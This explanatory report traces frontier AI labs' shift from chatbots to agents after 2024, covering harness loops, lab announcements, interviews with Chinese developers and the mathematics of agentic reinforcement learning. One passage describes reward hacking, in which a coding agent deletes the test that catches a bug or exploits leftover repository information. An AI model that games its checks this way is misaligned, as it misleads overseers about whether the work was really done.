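# From chatbots to agents, and from small to very large base models: how frontier AI development changed after 2024

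## What are the two shifts, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies do most of it: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and in China developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. Until 2024 their best-known products were chatbots, programs that answer a person's message with a message. Since then the companies have put more and more of their effort into agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Some have also gone back to building very large models, after a period when models became smaller. The industry uses the terms for both changes loosely, but one small job is enough to show what most of them mean.

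### One bug, fixed twice

Suppose an online shop's software charges tax twice whenever a customer enters a discount code. A programmer describes the fault to a chat model, a language model trained mainly to give a good reply to one message at a time, and pastes in the code that seems to be causing it. The model replies with a corrected version and an explanation. The programmer still has to put the new code in place and run the shop's tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. If the fault is in a file the programmer didn't paste, they go back to the model with the error message and try again.

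An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. Given the same complaint and access to the shop's code, it searches for the place that computes tax, opens two files, writes a short script that reproduces the double charge, changes a few lines and runs the tests. When one test fails, it reads the failure, edits the code again, reruns the tests and reports that the bug is gone. The programmer gets changed files as well as a message. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a formatting error to fix along the way.

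In both a chatbot and an agent, the model takes in tokens and puts out tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the software represents as a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the software around the model works in Codex. It combines its standing instructions with the user's request, converts the text to tokens and runs the model on them. The model's output is either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request in a set format to run a program, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the result to the end of the text so far and runs the model again on all of it. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the text grows with each, so the software has to keep it within the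 context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. When the text gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Engineers call this surrounding software the harness, or scaffolding. It runs commands, collects their output and enforces permissions, none of which the model can do itself. The environment is the setting in which the agent acts, which here is the shop's code and the computer that holds it. When developers use an environment for training, it also includes a way to score the result, such as the tests.

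*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference the loop makes by testing one model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with and without it on 2,294 real problem reports from 12 collections of Python software. Without the loop, a search program picked out the files most relevant to the report, and the model had to write the fix in a single reply. This fixed 1.31% of the problems, at an average of $0.13 per successful fix. With the loop, the model could search, open and edit files and run code within a $4 budget. This fixed 12.47%, at an average of $1.59 per successful fix. The successful runs took a median of 12 steps, and most of the later steps were a cycle of editing and running code.

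Those success rates are now long out of date, but the comparison still matters because the model was identical in both conditions. The harness also made a substantial difference. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% with a plain command line and 18% with search and editing commands that Yang and colleagues had designed for it. However, each fix cost about twelve times as much with the agent as with a single reply. Some of the agent's lead may therefore come from more computation, which the experiment does not separate from the value of seeing test results.

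### How developers make a model

A model is a very large set of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that determine which tokens come out. Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned a great deal about language, code and the world but has not been trained to be useful. Given the shop's bug report, a base model might well write a second bug report, since that is a plausible continuation.

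Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers usually first train the model to imitate good examples, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences between replies, which suits a chat model, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a test passes. Agentic RL applies this method to tasks with many steps, where the model acts in an environment and is scored afterwards. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In the shop example, a rollout would run from the first file search to the last test, and the score would depend on whether the tests passed.

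Scores of this kind encourage reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job. For example, an agent could "fix" the tax bug by deleting the test that detects it. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, a March 2026 essay by Lin, a former member of Alibaba's Qwen model team, describes a subtler case in which a coding agent exploits future information left in the repository.

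Xiaomi's published specifications for *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, for example, list a base model and a finished model as separate downloads. Pretraining used 27 trillion tokens. Post-training then added imitation of examples, large-scale agentic RL and a form of distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to pass some of a larger model's ability to a smaller one. MiMo is an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters and run them. Most leading American models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the company's computers and cannot download the parameters.

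The same listing gives two sizes for the model, 1.02 trillion total parameters and 42 billion active parameters. Total parameters are all the numbers in the model. Active parameters are those used for a given token, here about 4% of the total. The two differ because the model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts ("experts"), only a few of which work on any one token. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this design keeps the network's capacity very large while requiring much less computation. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.

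The distinction between total and active parameters affects how much computation training requires. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. By that rule, a dense model with 1.02 trillion parameters would have needed about 24 times as much computation as Xiaomi's for the same 27 trillion tokens. The distinction also makes "large" ambiguous. Xiaomi's model has nearly six times as many total parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter dense model from 2020, but uses only about a quarter as many for each token.

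### Workflows, agents and the ground between

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows from agents by whether code or the model determines the sequence of steps. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence in code and the model carries out steps within it. In an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. A program that calls a model several times may therefore be a workflow rather than an agent. The post calls both "agentic systems". The software developer Simon Willison, in a commentary with the same title, praised the post for defining the term at all and complained that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition.

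A workflow for the tax bug might use one model call to identify the file most likely to contain the bug, a second to write a fix and a third to write a test. Ordinary code would then run the test and accept or reject the fix. This is predictable and fairly cheap, but the workflow will miss the cause if it lies in a settings file that none of the fixed steps open. Anthropic therefore recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones where the number of steps can't be predicted. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and says a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications.

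A workflow can do worse than a single reply, because its success depends on how well the programmer predicted what the task would require. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) compared workflows, single replies and agents on problems in JavaScript programs. It is a visual counterpart to SWE-bench, the set of problem reports that Yang and colleagues had used. Interactive agents fixed 11.5% of the problems on average, and single-reply systems fixed 5.5%. Agentless, a repair system with a fixed sequence of steps, fixed 3.9%.

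In practice, being an agent is a matter of degree. The line is blurred even in Anthropic's own scheme, which classifies a system as a workflow when a central model breaks a job into subtasks and hands them to other models, although that central model decides much of what happens. Other definitions set different thresholds. Yang and colleagues count a model as an agent whenever it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. The stricter definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires the pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. A coding tool that waits for a person's approval before every command meets Yang and colleagues' definition but arguably not the glossary's.

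It is more useful to ask how many steps a system takes on its own, how freely it chooses them and how often a person checks. The tax bug is near the low end of this scale of autonomy. A job that the payments company Stripe reported for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is toward the high end. According to KrASIA's *Xiaomi’s Luo Fuli says Claude Fable 5 is an interim step*, the model took a day to complete a change across a codebase of 50 million lines that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

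Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, fall between chat models and agents. RL has taught them to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they can do this without using anything outside the conversation. *Thinking, searching, and acting*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, treats thinking as one of three basic abilities of these models. The other two, searching and acting, make them agents.

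### The two claims

The first claim is that AI labs now train their models to act rather than converse. Lin describes this as a move from an era of training models to one of training agents. When Xiaomi presented its MiMo-V2-Pro model in March 2026, it used the heading "From chat to agent" and described a model "built to complete tasks". Anthropic claims in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, its announcement of Fable 5, that the model's lead over the company's earlier ones grows as tasks become longer and more complex.

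This is a claim about training, so a product with "agent" in its name does not prove it. GPT-4 Turbo became a passable agent in 2024 through a harness alone, with no change to its parameters. Better evidence would be post-training that consists of many-step tasks, such as Xiaomi reports. The phrase "instead of" also needs qualifying, because Lin recalls that in 2025 many of Qwen's commercial customers still wanted quick, cheap, direct replies for bulk work, and the team released separate models partly to serve them. Agents still write to users too, and Codex ends every turn with a message to its user.

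The second claim is that base models have gone from small to very large. Xiaomi says MiMo-V2-Pro has more than a trillion parameters in total, roughly three times as many as MiMo-V2-Flash. Fortune's *Anthropic says testing Mythos powerful new AI model after data leak* (2026) reported the March 2026 discovery of a draft post that Anthropic had mistakenly left in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described a new tier of model as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", which had been the company's most powerful until then.

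How much frontier models appear to have grown depends on the starting date, because they shrank after GPT-4 before they grew. Erdil puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 1.8 trillion parameters and estimates its 2024 successor, GPT-4o, at around 200 billion, a figure inferred from price and speed that could be off by a factor of two. A trillion-parameter model is about five times the size of GPT-4o but only a little over half the size of GPT-4, so starting in late 2024 makes the growth look larger. Growth also did not begin everywhere at once. As late as June 2025, Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (2025) observed that the leading labs' released models had mostly stopped getting bigger.

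There is also very little data on the size of the closed models. Anthropic's leaked draft says "larger" but gives no parameter count. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, thinks Fable 5 may be several times the size of the strongest open-weight models, but KrASIA reports this as speculation, and she works for a competitor.

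## How have the labs described the move from conversation to agents?

OpenAI included agents in its plans before it had one to sell. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a five-level scale of AI progress. The levels, from lowest to highest, were chatbots; reasoners, which solve problems about as well as an educated person; agents; innovators, which help with invention; and organisations, which can do the work of a whole company. OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. On this scale, agents are a later stage of the same progress as chatbots, with reasoning as the stage between them.

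In March 2026, Li (李, 2026) used a five-level scale in the same order to date recent history in *OpenClaw001*, a set of Chinese training slides. ChatGPT stands for conversation (January 2023), DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning (January 2025) and OpenClaw for agents (January 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework, in effect a harness that anyone can download and connect to a model of their choice. Peter Steinberger started it on his own, and it collected 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about 60 days. Li dates each level by when people outside the industry noticed it, which puts the start of the agent era about a year after the labs announced it.

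### Announcing an era

Google announced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for the "agentic era". The model most developers could try that day was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and fairly small. The agents were mostly prototypes. One, Project Mariner, operated a web browser, and Google let only a small group of testers use it.

In "Reflections", a blog post of January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and change what companies produce. Within weeks OpenAI released Operator, which used images of a web page to click and type on it for the user. OpenAI offered it first to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Deep research, released in February, searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a report. In July the company combined the two as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI mostly described these products by the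 tasks users could hand over to them, though it also disclosed that it had trained the model behind deep research with RL on browsing tasks.

Anthropic presented the change less dramatically. It was selling a working tool to programmers and had little need to announce a new era. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a programmer's command line, and it released Claude 4 in May. Lin's March 2026 essay calls the company's presentation of both models restrained. Claude 3.7 let customers choose between an ordinary reply and extended thinking, and let developers cap the amount of thinking. Claude 4 could use tools while reasoning, and by then Anthropic was naming coding, long-running tasks and agent workflows as its main goals.

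Alibaba's Qwen team declared a move to agents in April 2025, when its post for Qwen3 described the field as "transitioning from an era focused on training models to one centered on training agents". Lin quotes the sentence in the version of the essay reprinted in TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. Qwen3 itself was still a product of the reasoning period. Its main novelty was its "hybrid thinking modes", which let one model either answer at once or reason at length. The post-training stages that Lin names are also about reasoning: long worked examples, RL for reasoning, then a stage to fuse the two modes. The sentence about agents appeared alongside the team's hopes for later models, which would learn from an environment's feedback over long tasks.

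Three Chinese labs used wording closer to the slogan that summer. Moonshot AI presented Kimi K2 in July under the title "Open Agentic Intelligence". Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on 28 July as a single model for reasoning, coding and agent work. DeepSeek introduced V3.1 in August as its "first step toward the agent era", and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since drawn up a roadmap with agents as the current stage. GLM-4.5 and V3.1 also offered a choice between thinking and non-thinking modes, as Claude 3.7 and Qwen3 had. They therefore belonged to both the reasoning period and the agent period, which makes it hard to date a clean break between the two.

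### What the Chinese labs said in Beijing

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua and Zhipu held AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing where several of the people behind these models explained their choices. Two English translations are available, an abridged one in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* and another in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Their wording differs considerably, so they are more reliable for the speakers' arguments than for their exact words.

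Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, gave a commercial reason for leaving chat. According to Geopolitechs, Zhipu hurried to launch a chat system in 2023, but when it came out around August or September, a dozen large models were already on the market and none had attracted the users their makers expected. Tang concluded that chat alone did not solve real problems. He had also expected chat to replace search, but Google reinvented itself. With the rise of DeepSeek, he considered the "chat wars" over. After intense internal debate at the start of 2025, Zhipu bet on coding.

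In ChinaTalk's version of his remarks at the summit, Tang said that users had asked GLM-4.5 to build a playable copy of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single instruction, and that the result was full of bugs. Zhipu responded by collecting a large number of programming environments and using them for RL with automatically checkable rewards, along with some examples to imitate. Tang credits this for the company's later scores on SWE-bench. His account is one of the more useful ones because it links a named failure to a specific change in training, though he was also promoting a company that had just listed its shares in Hong Kong.

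Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, described the change in terms of how much text a model has to handle. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he argued that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats the older LSTM design mainly on long texts, and that agents need to handle long texts. Each tool call adds to the text, as in the Codex loop. According to the same summary, Kimi K2 can carry out two to three hundred steps of tool calls and is China's first agent model, though Zhipu might dispute that it was first.

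In a talk called "Towards a Generalist Agent", Lin, then the technical lead of Qwen, recalled that a year or two earlier a coding model received a competition problem and produced an answer. The job had since become maintaining a software project, which begins with opening a folder, looking at the file names and deciding which file to read. Lin considered even these first steps interaction with an environment. In the panel discussion he went further and said that the model is the agent and the agent is the product. On that view, a lab that improves its model is also building its product, and has an advantage over companies that build applications around someone else's model. Alibaba has a commercial interest in this view because its cloud business sells access to Qwen.

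The translations differ on whether agents had already reached this stage. In ChinaTalk's version, Lin says that agents have now become something people delegate work to, without constant back-and-forth. In the Geopolitechs version, he says that future agents should be like this. Given this difference, neither version should be used as evidence of what Qwen's agents could do in January 2026.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was the least inclined to see a break. In his view, AI for business was progressing with little radical innovation. Labs were steadily making models larger through pretraining and then training them on real tasks, and the models kept getting more useful. He thought consumers had hardly noticed. To most of them, ChatGPT felt much as it had a year earlier, and they used it as a better search engine, especially in China.

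Business customers were different because errors cost them money. Yao imagined an employee on $200,000 a year with ten tasks a day, of which a strong model can do eight or nine and a weaker one five or six. With the weaker model, the employee must also spend time finding out which five or six it got right. He said this is why many Americans will pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. Yao's account explains why agents appeared first as tools for programmers and why a company like Anthropic, which has many business customers, did well out of them. It also suited his new employer, Tencent, whose strength is in consumer apps. Yao argued that consumer AI needs better context about the user, such as a WeChat chat history, more than it needs a stronger model.

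The next day, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) summed up the meeting's theme as a shift from a "Chat" phase to an "Agent" phase. That summary is close to Tang's remark about the chat wars, but not to Yao's account of steady improvement.

### The slogan as a sales pitch

Zhipu followed in February 2026 with GLM-5, which it presented as a move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and largely accepts what the model writes, to "agentic engineering". Zhipu was now contrasting two ways of using a coding model, rather than contrasting agents with conversation.

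Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro followed in March. Under the heading "From chat to agent", the company attributes the change to larger-scale post-training on a broader range of agent tasks, and says it used both imitation and RL across many different harnesses. This explanation is fairly specific, although Xiaomi does not say how many tasks it used or what share of the training they made up.

The rest of the announcement markets the model to people who run agents. Xiaomi describes MiMo-V2-Pro as the "native brain" of OpenClaw and reports a score of 61.5 on ClawEval, a test for that framework, against 66.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiMo-V2-Pro cost $3 per million output tokens for requests of up to 256,000 tokens, while Opus cost $25. Xiaomi also offered a week of free access through five agent frameworks, including OpenClaw. Before the launch, it had released an early version anonymously, as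 Hunter Alpha, on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. That version processed more than a trillion tokens, and the applications that used it most were all coding tools.

Companies such as Xiaomi charge by the token, and an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it goes back over a growing text at every step. At AGI-Next, Lin had said that several American companies that sell access to models were surprised by how many tokens their coding customers used, and that he had not yet seen that level of demand in China. A company that charges by the token earns more when its customers move from chat to agents, whether or not its training has changed. Xiaomi's description may still be accurate, but the company would have had a motive to use the same heading even if the technical change had been smaller.

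### Junyang Lin's two transitions

Lin announced his departure from Qwen on 4 March 2026, according to 网易's *林俊旸离职后首发长文*, and posted his essay on X on 26 March. The essay makes the fullest argument for the shift to agents by anyone from a major lab, and divides recent history into two transitions.

The earlier transition, marked by o1 and R1, was from scaling pretraining to scaling post-training for reasoning. Large-scale RL needs many consistent scores. Human preferences are a weak signal because people may prefer an answer that only sounds right. Programs can check answers in mathematics, code and logic, so developers could train for correctness instead of plausibility. This required generating rollouts in bulk, verifying them quickly and keeping the training stable. RL, previously a light addition to imitation training, became a major engineering system of its own.

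Before he turns to agents, Lin discusses Qwen's difficulties at length. At the start of 2025, many on the team wanted one model that would adjust to each request by answering immediately, thinking for a while or using a great deal of computation. Qwen3 was an attempt at this. Lin attributes the trouble to the data. Customers value a direct-reply model for being brief, quick and reliable in following format instructions, while a reasoning model is useful because it uses more tokens, explores alternatives and keeps a long argument coherent. When developers mix the two kinds of training data carelessly, the reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive, and the short replies become less reliable and more expensive. "We did not get everything right," Lin admits. Qwen went back to separate models later that year.

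Lin still thinks one model can do both, provided that it has a continuous range of effort and chooses sensibly within it. He calls Anthropic a useful corrective. A longer chain of reasoning does not make a model more intelligent, he argues, and a model that reasons about everything at the same length may be failing to set priorities. In his reading of Anthropic's releases, the intended work should determine the kind of thinking, so a coding model should think in ways that help it navigate a codebase, divide up a job and recover from errors.

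Lin then turns to the shift from reasoning to "agentic thinking", which he defines as thinking in order to act. Developers judge a reasoning model by its final answer, such as a proof or a piece of code. He argues that they should judge an agent by whether it can keep making progress while it interacts with an environment. An agent has to decide when to stop thinking and act, choose which tool to use, work with observations that may be incomplete or misleading, revise its plan after a failure, and remain coherent over many tool calls. A pure reasoning model can mostly avoid these problems because nothing outside its own text changes while it works.

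Lin concludes that developers used to train a model and now train a model together with its environment or, more concretely, an agent with its harness. This makes the environment a research subject in its own right, and he expects companies to compete more on the quality of their environments and harnesses than on RL algorithms. He lists several engineering difficulties, such as slow tools and reward hacking. He expects developers to move next from training agents to training systems, in which one agent plans and distributes work, others act as specialists, and sub-agents carry out narrow tasks.

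The essay mixes report with prediction. Lin writes that the object of training "has shifted", but he only expects agentic thinking to become dominant, and says it may replace much of the long, isolated reasoning of the o1 type. He thinks an advanced system should be free to search, simulate and run code even in hard mathematics. He offers no experiments or figures for any of this. His first-hand evidence is strongest on the attempt to merge reasoning with direct replies, which has little to do with agents. For the agentic part, he relies on other companies' announcements and on an argument about what interactive tasks require. The argument is good, but it shows only what labs would have to change to train agents well, not that they have made those changes.

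The move to reasoning shifted effort from one stage of training to another, while the move to agents stays within post-training and still uses RL, but changes the setting in which the model is scored. A reader could accept everything Lin says about environments and still see agentic RL as the second half of the change that began with o1.

Lin had no model to sell by then, so he had less reason to be biased than in January. TMTPost judged that the essay contained nothing new at the frontier, that it drew attention mainly because of who wrote it, and that it might hint at his next company or research direction. Lin does remark in the essay that building environments has become a real category of start-up.

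### Luo Fuli and the "chat era"

Luo Fuli gives the neatest description, though the wording may not be hers. She worked at Alibaba and DeepSeek before taking over Xiaomi's model team in November 2025, according to Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026). On 24 April 2026 Zhang Xiaojun released a three-and-a-half-hour interview with her in Chinese. *AI's Self-Evolution Threatens Work*, an AI-generated English summary of the interview, reports that Luo described a shift from a chat era dominated by pretraining to an agent era dominated by post-training. It also calls this shift the "second act" of a war between large models, a phrase that sounds more like the programme's introduction than something Luo said.

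The Chinese title of the episode, as listed in traeai's *对罗福莉3.5小时访谈* (2026), supports part of this. According to it, the AI paradigm has already changed enormously and the agent paradigm 很吃后训练 (roughly, "leans heavily on post-training"). The emphasis on post-training is therefore probably Luo's own, although titles are usually the host's work. The title doesn't mention a chat era or pretraining, so the pairing of two eras with two training stages is best treated as somebody's paraphrase.

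Luo's account of how she came to this view is mostly about a harness called OpenClaw. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, another summary of her account, says she discovered it over the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, talked to it from two until six in the morning with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and spent $1,000 on the first day. She then rebuilt its memory and its system for coordinating several agents, and tried it with weaker models, including one small enough to run on a phone or similar device. She says these weaker models did things in OpenClaw that she had thought impossible for them, and that research that used to take 30 to 40 weeks now took three or four. The summary gives no measurement to support the tenfold figure, and it is hard to know what she counted.

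If weak models improved that much under a new harness, post-training cannot have caused the improvement, just as it did not cause GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in SWE-agent. Luo's experience is therefore only indirect evidence that agents depend on post-training. Presumably, a developer who has seen what a harness can do will want to train the next model to work inside one.

The AI-generated summary also reports Luo's explanation of why the leading labs concentrate on code. An agent needs to handle very long texts, and Luo says that only code and books come in lengths of 128,000 to a million tokens. The useful connections in a book are scattered, whereas the files of a software project depend closely on one another, so code is the only training material that is both long and dense with useful connections. Tang chose coding for quite a different reason, which was that chat had not been profitable,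 but both explanations may well be right.

Xiaomi had a model to promote that month, because it opened the MiMo-V2.5 series to the public in April, with the Pro version under the heading "Stronger Agent, Longer Focus". Luo also said that Xiaomi had moved from prices based on cost to prices based on value, a change that the summary links to its post-training for agents. A company can charge more for an agent that finishes a day's work than for a chatbot's reply, so the idea of an agent era helps to justify the new prices as well as the new model. But Luo was also critical of competitors and of the current state of the field. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June for what it called long-horizon agentic work, she described it as an interim-stage product, KrASIA reported.

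### ChatGPT stops being mainly a chatbot

The same week, in June 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" built around Codex and agents that perform tasks for the user. Gangwar (2026) summarised the report for Android Authority in *ChatGPT is getting an overhaul because 'Chat is dead'* and expected the first changes within weeks. In this account, OpenAI wanted to lead ChatGPT's users toward higher-value products that bring in revenue.

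The headline's "Chat is dead" is an exaggeration, since people would still tell the new ChatGPT what they wanted by typing to it. OpenAI already had Codex and had been selling agents since Operator, so redesigning the ChatGPT app to put them at the front is evidence of where the company expected to make money, but little evidence of how it trained its models. Yao had observed in January that most consumers felt no difference between one year's ChatGPT and the next, and the redesign can be read as OpenAI's attempt to change that.

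In a conversation with a Tencent colleague on 5 June, published by 凤凰网科技 as *姚顺雨汤道生对话实录* (2026), Yao compared pretraining and post-training to a universal hammer that can strike any nail. He said the method had matured and the harder task was now to find good problems to use it on. He gave Tencent's many products as a reason for having joined the company, so these remarks, too, were partly promotional.

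### Where the accounts put the break

OpenAI and Google define the shift by their products. Google named the era of agents when its own were still prototypes, and OpenAI's announcements, from Operator to the new ChatGPT, are about jobs that a user can hand over. Both companies have enormous numbers of chat users and would like them to do more things, including more expensive ones. The date of a shift defined this way could be almost anywhere between December 2024 and June 2026, depending on whether one counts the announcement, the first release or the moment the public took notice.

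Xiaomi places the change in the training method. So does Luo, if the summaries represent her fairly, and Tang's story of the failed game suggests the same. Xiaomi sells its models largely to people who run them in other companies' harnesses, especially OpenClaw. Its product is the trained model, so it naturally looks for the change there. Claims about training are also the easiest to test, because a lab either trained on many-step tasks or did not, and outsiders can check some of the results on models whose parameters are public.

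Lin's essay locates the break in the whole system of model and environment, which was a change of emphasis for him. In January, as Alibaba's technical lead, he said that the model is the agent, and that a lab that keeps pushing the model's limits will arrive at agents. In March, when he no longer had a model to sell, he wrote that the advantage would come from environments and harnesses. The positions are compatible, since a model trained inside its harness may absorb much of what the harness used to do. But the January view implies that a company without its own frontier model will eventually lose its business to a competitor that has one, while the March view implies that it might still build something the big labs need.

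The speakers are most credible when their statements did not help their sales. Tang admitted that GLM-4.5 could not build the game. Lin conceded that Qwen's merged model had fallen short. Yao, who had researched agents himself, told an audience looking for the next paradigm that he saw mostly larger models and diligent training on real tasks.

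## What changes technically when a model is trained to act?

Chat models and agents both go through RL, but training a model to act changes what it produces and how much happens before it receives a score. Most of the public detail about training agents concerns Chinese open-weight models, because Xiaomi and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, publish long technical reports on how they train, while the leading American labs reveal much less.

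### What the model produces and what scores it

To train a chat model on human preferences, a developer collects pairs of replies to the same message and asks people which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how much people would like a given reply. During RL, the chat model writes a complete reply and the reward model gives it a single score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also describes direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that needs no separate reward model and uses the stored pairs to raise the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model on what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer replies that don't work.

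RL with checkable answers replaces the reward model with a test of correctness. The model still writes a single response, although this may include thousands of tokens of reasoning. A program then compares its answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests, and the score is often 1 or 0. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi combines such programs with a language model that acts as judge. The model being trained cannot use the test results, because they arrive after it has finished and go only to the training algorithm.

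In agentic RL, the model sees the results of its actions as it produces a rollout. Xiaomi took many of its coding tasks from real problem reports on GitHub. The model could read and edit files and run commands, and tests determined its reward. For web development, Xiaomi ran the finished page in a browser and recorded a video, which a vision model scored for appearance and function. The main reward usually comes at the end of a rollout, though a developer can add smaller rewards for progress.

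Labs that train agents still use the older methods. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model ranks pairs of its own replies against written criteria for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer. To keep these judgements sound, Moonshot continues to train the judge on tasks with checkable answers. Xiaomi also uses a language model with a scoring guide to train for helpfulness and safety.

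### One decision or many

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how each action changes the situation, and the rewards. Zhang and colleagues treat a chat reply as the simplest possible case, with one situation (the prompt) and one action (the whole reply). They include tasks with checkable answers, because using a program to check the answer only changes how the reward is calculated. An agent's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent takes many actions and sees only part of the situation at any time.

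| Symbol | Meaning | Chat reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | State: the full situation | s₀, the prompt | sₜ, the situation at step t, such as every file on the computer |
| o | Observation: what the model sees | The whole prompt | oₜ, a part of sₜ, such as one open file |
| a | Action | The entire reply | aₜ, either text or a tool call |
| P | Transition: what happens next | The task ends | The probability of each next state sₜ₊₁, given sₜ and aₜ |
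| R | Reward | r(a), given once | R(sₜ, aₜ), given on completion, sometimes for progress, and otherwise 0 |
| T | Number of steps | 1 | More than 1 |
| γ | Discount on later rewards | 1, meaning no discount | Between 0 and 1 |
| J | What training maximises | E[r(a)] | E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] |

In the last row, E is the average over the attempts the model tends to make, and Σ adds up the steps from t = 0 to T − 1. The discount, γ, makes an early reward worth more than a late one. If γ is 0.99, a reward after 100 steps counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Not every formulation includes a discount. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) uses a single outcome reward between 0 and 1, given after the last turn.

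The agent's policy, written π, is the set of probabilities that the model gives to its possible next actions. These probabilities need to depend on more than the current observation. For example, an agent that has opened the shop's tax file needs to remember the bug report it read three steps earlier. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the policy depend on the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains everything the agent has seen and done, while Zhang and colleagues' notation includes only the current observation. For a language model, the history is the growing text in its context window.

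Interaction with an outside environment distinguishes an agent from a chat model better than the number of steps does. The number of steps depends partly on what counts as a step. If every token counted as an action, a chat reply would have thousands of steps, but nothing outside the model's own text changes while it writes. An agent receives information that it did not write and often could not have predicted, such as the contents of a settings file. Its actions also have lasting effects, so a file it deletes at step 5 is still missing at step 50.

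### From scores to changed parameters

Once the scores are in, an algorithm has to decide which outputs to make more likely. The standard method for chat models, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network about as large as the model to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek made popular, avoids that expense by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with one another:

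Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

Here n is the number of attempts, Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their mean. The result, Âᵢ, is the attempt's advantage, or how much better it did than the group.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the tax bug and two of them pass the tests. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

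If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason developers select tasks by difficulty. Among mathematics and logic problems, Moonshot kept only those that Kimi K2 solved some of the time after imitation training. Xiaomi also filtered tasks by pass rate.

GRPO then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity:

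L = (1/n) Σᵢ min(ρᵢÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ)

For a given action in attempt i, ρᵢ is the probability the updated model gives the action, divided by the probability the old model gave it during the attempt. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old model gave an action a probability of 10%. If the attempt succeeded, the formula rewards raising that probability, but only up to 12%. If it failed, the formula rewards lowering it, but only down to 8%. These limits prevent a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the model drastically.

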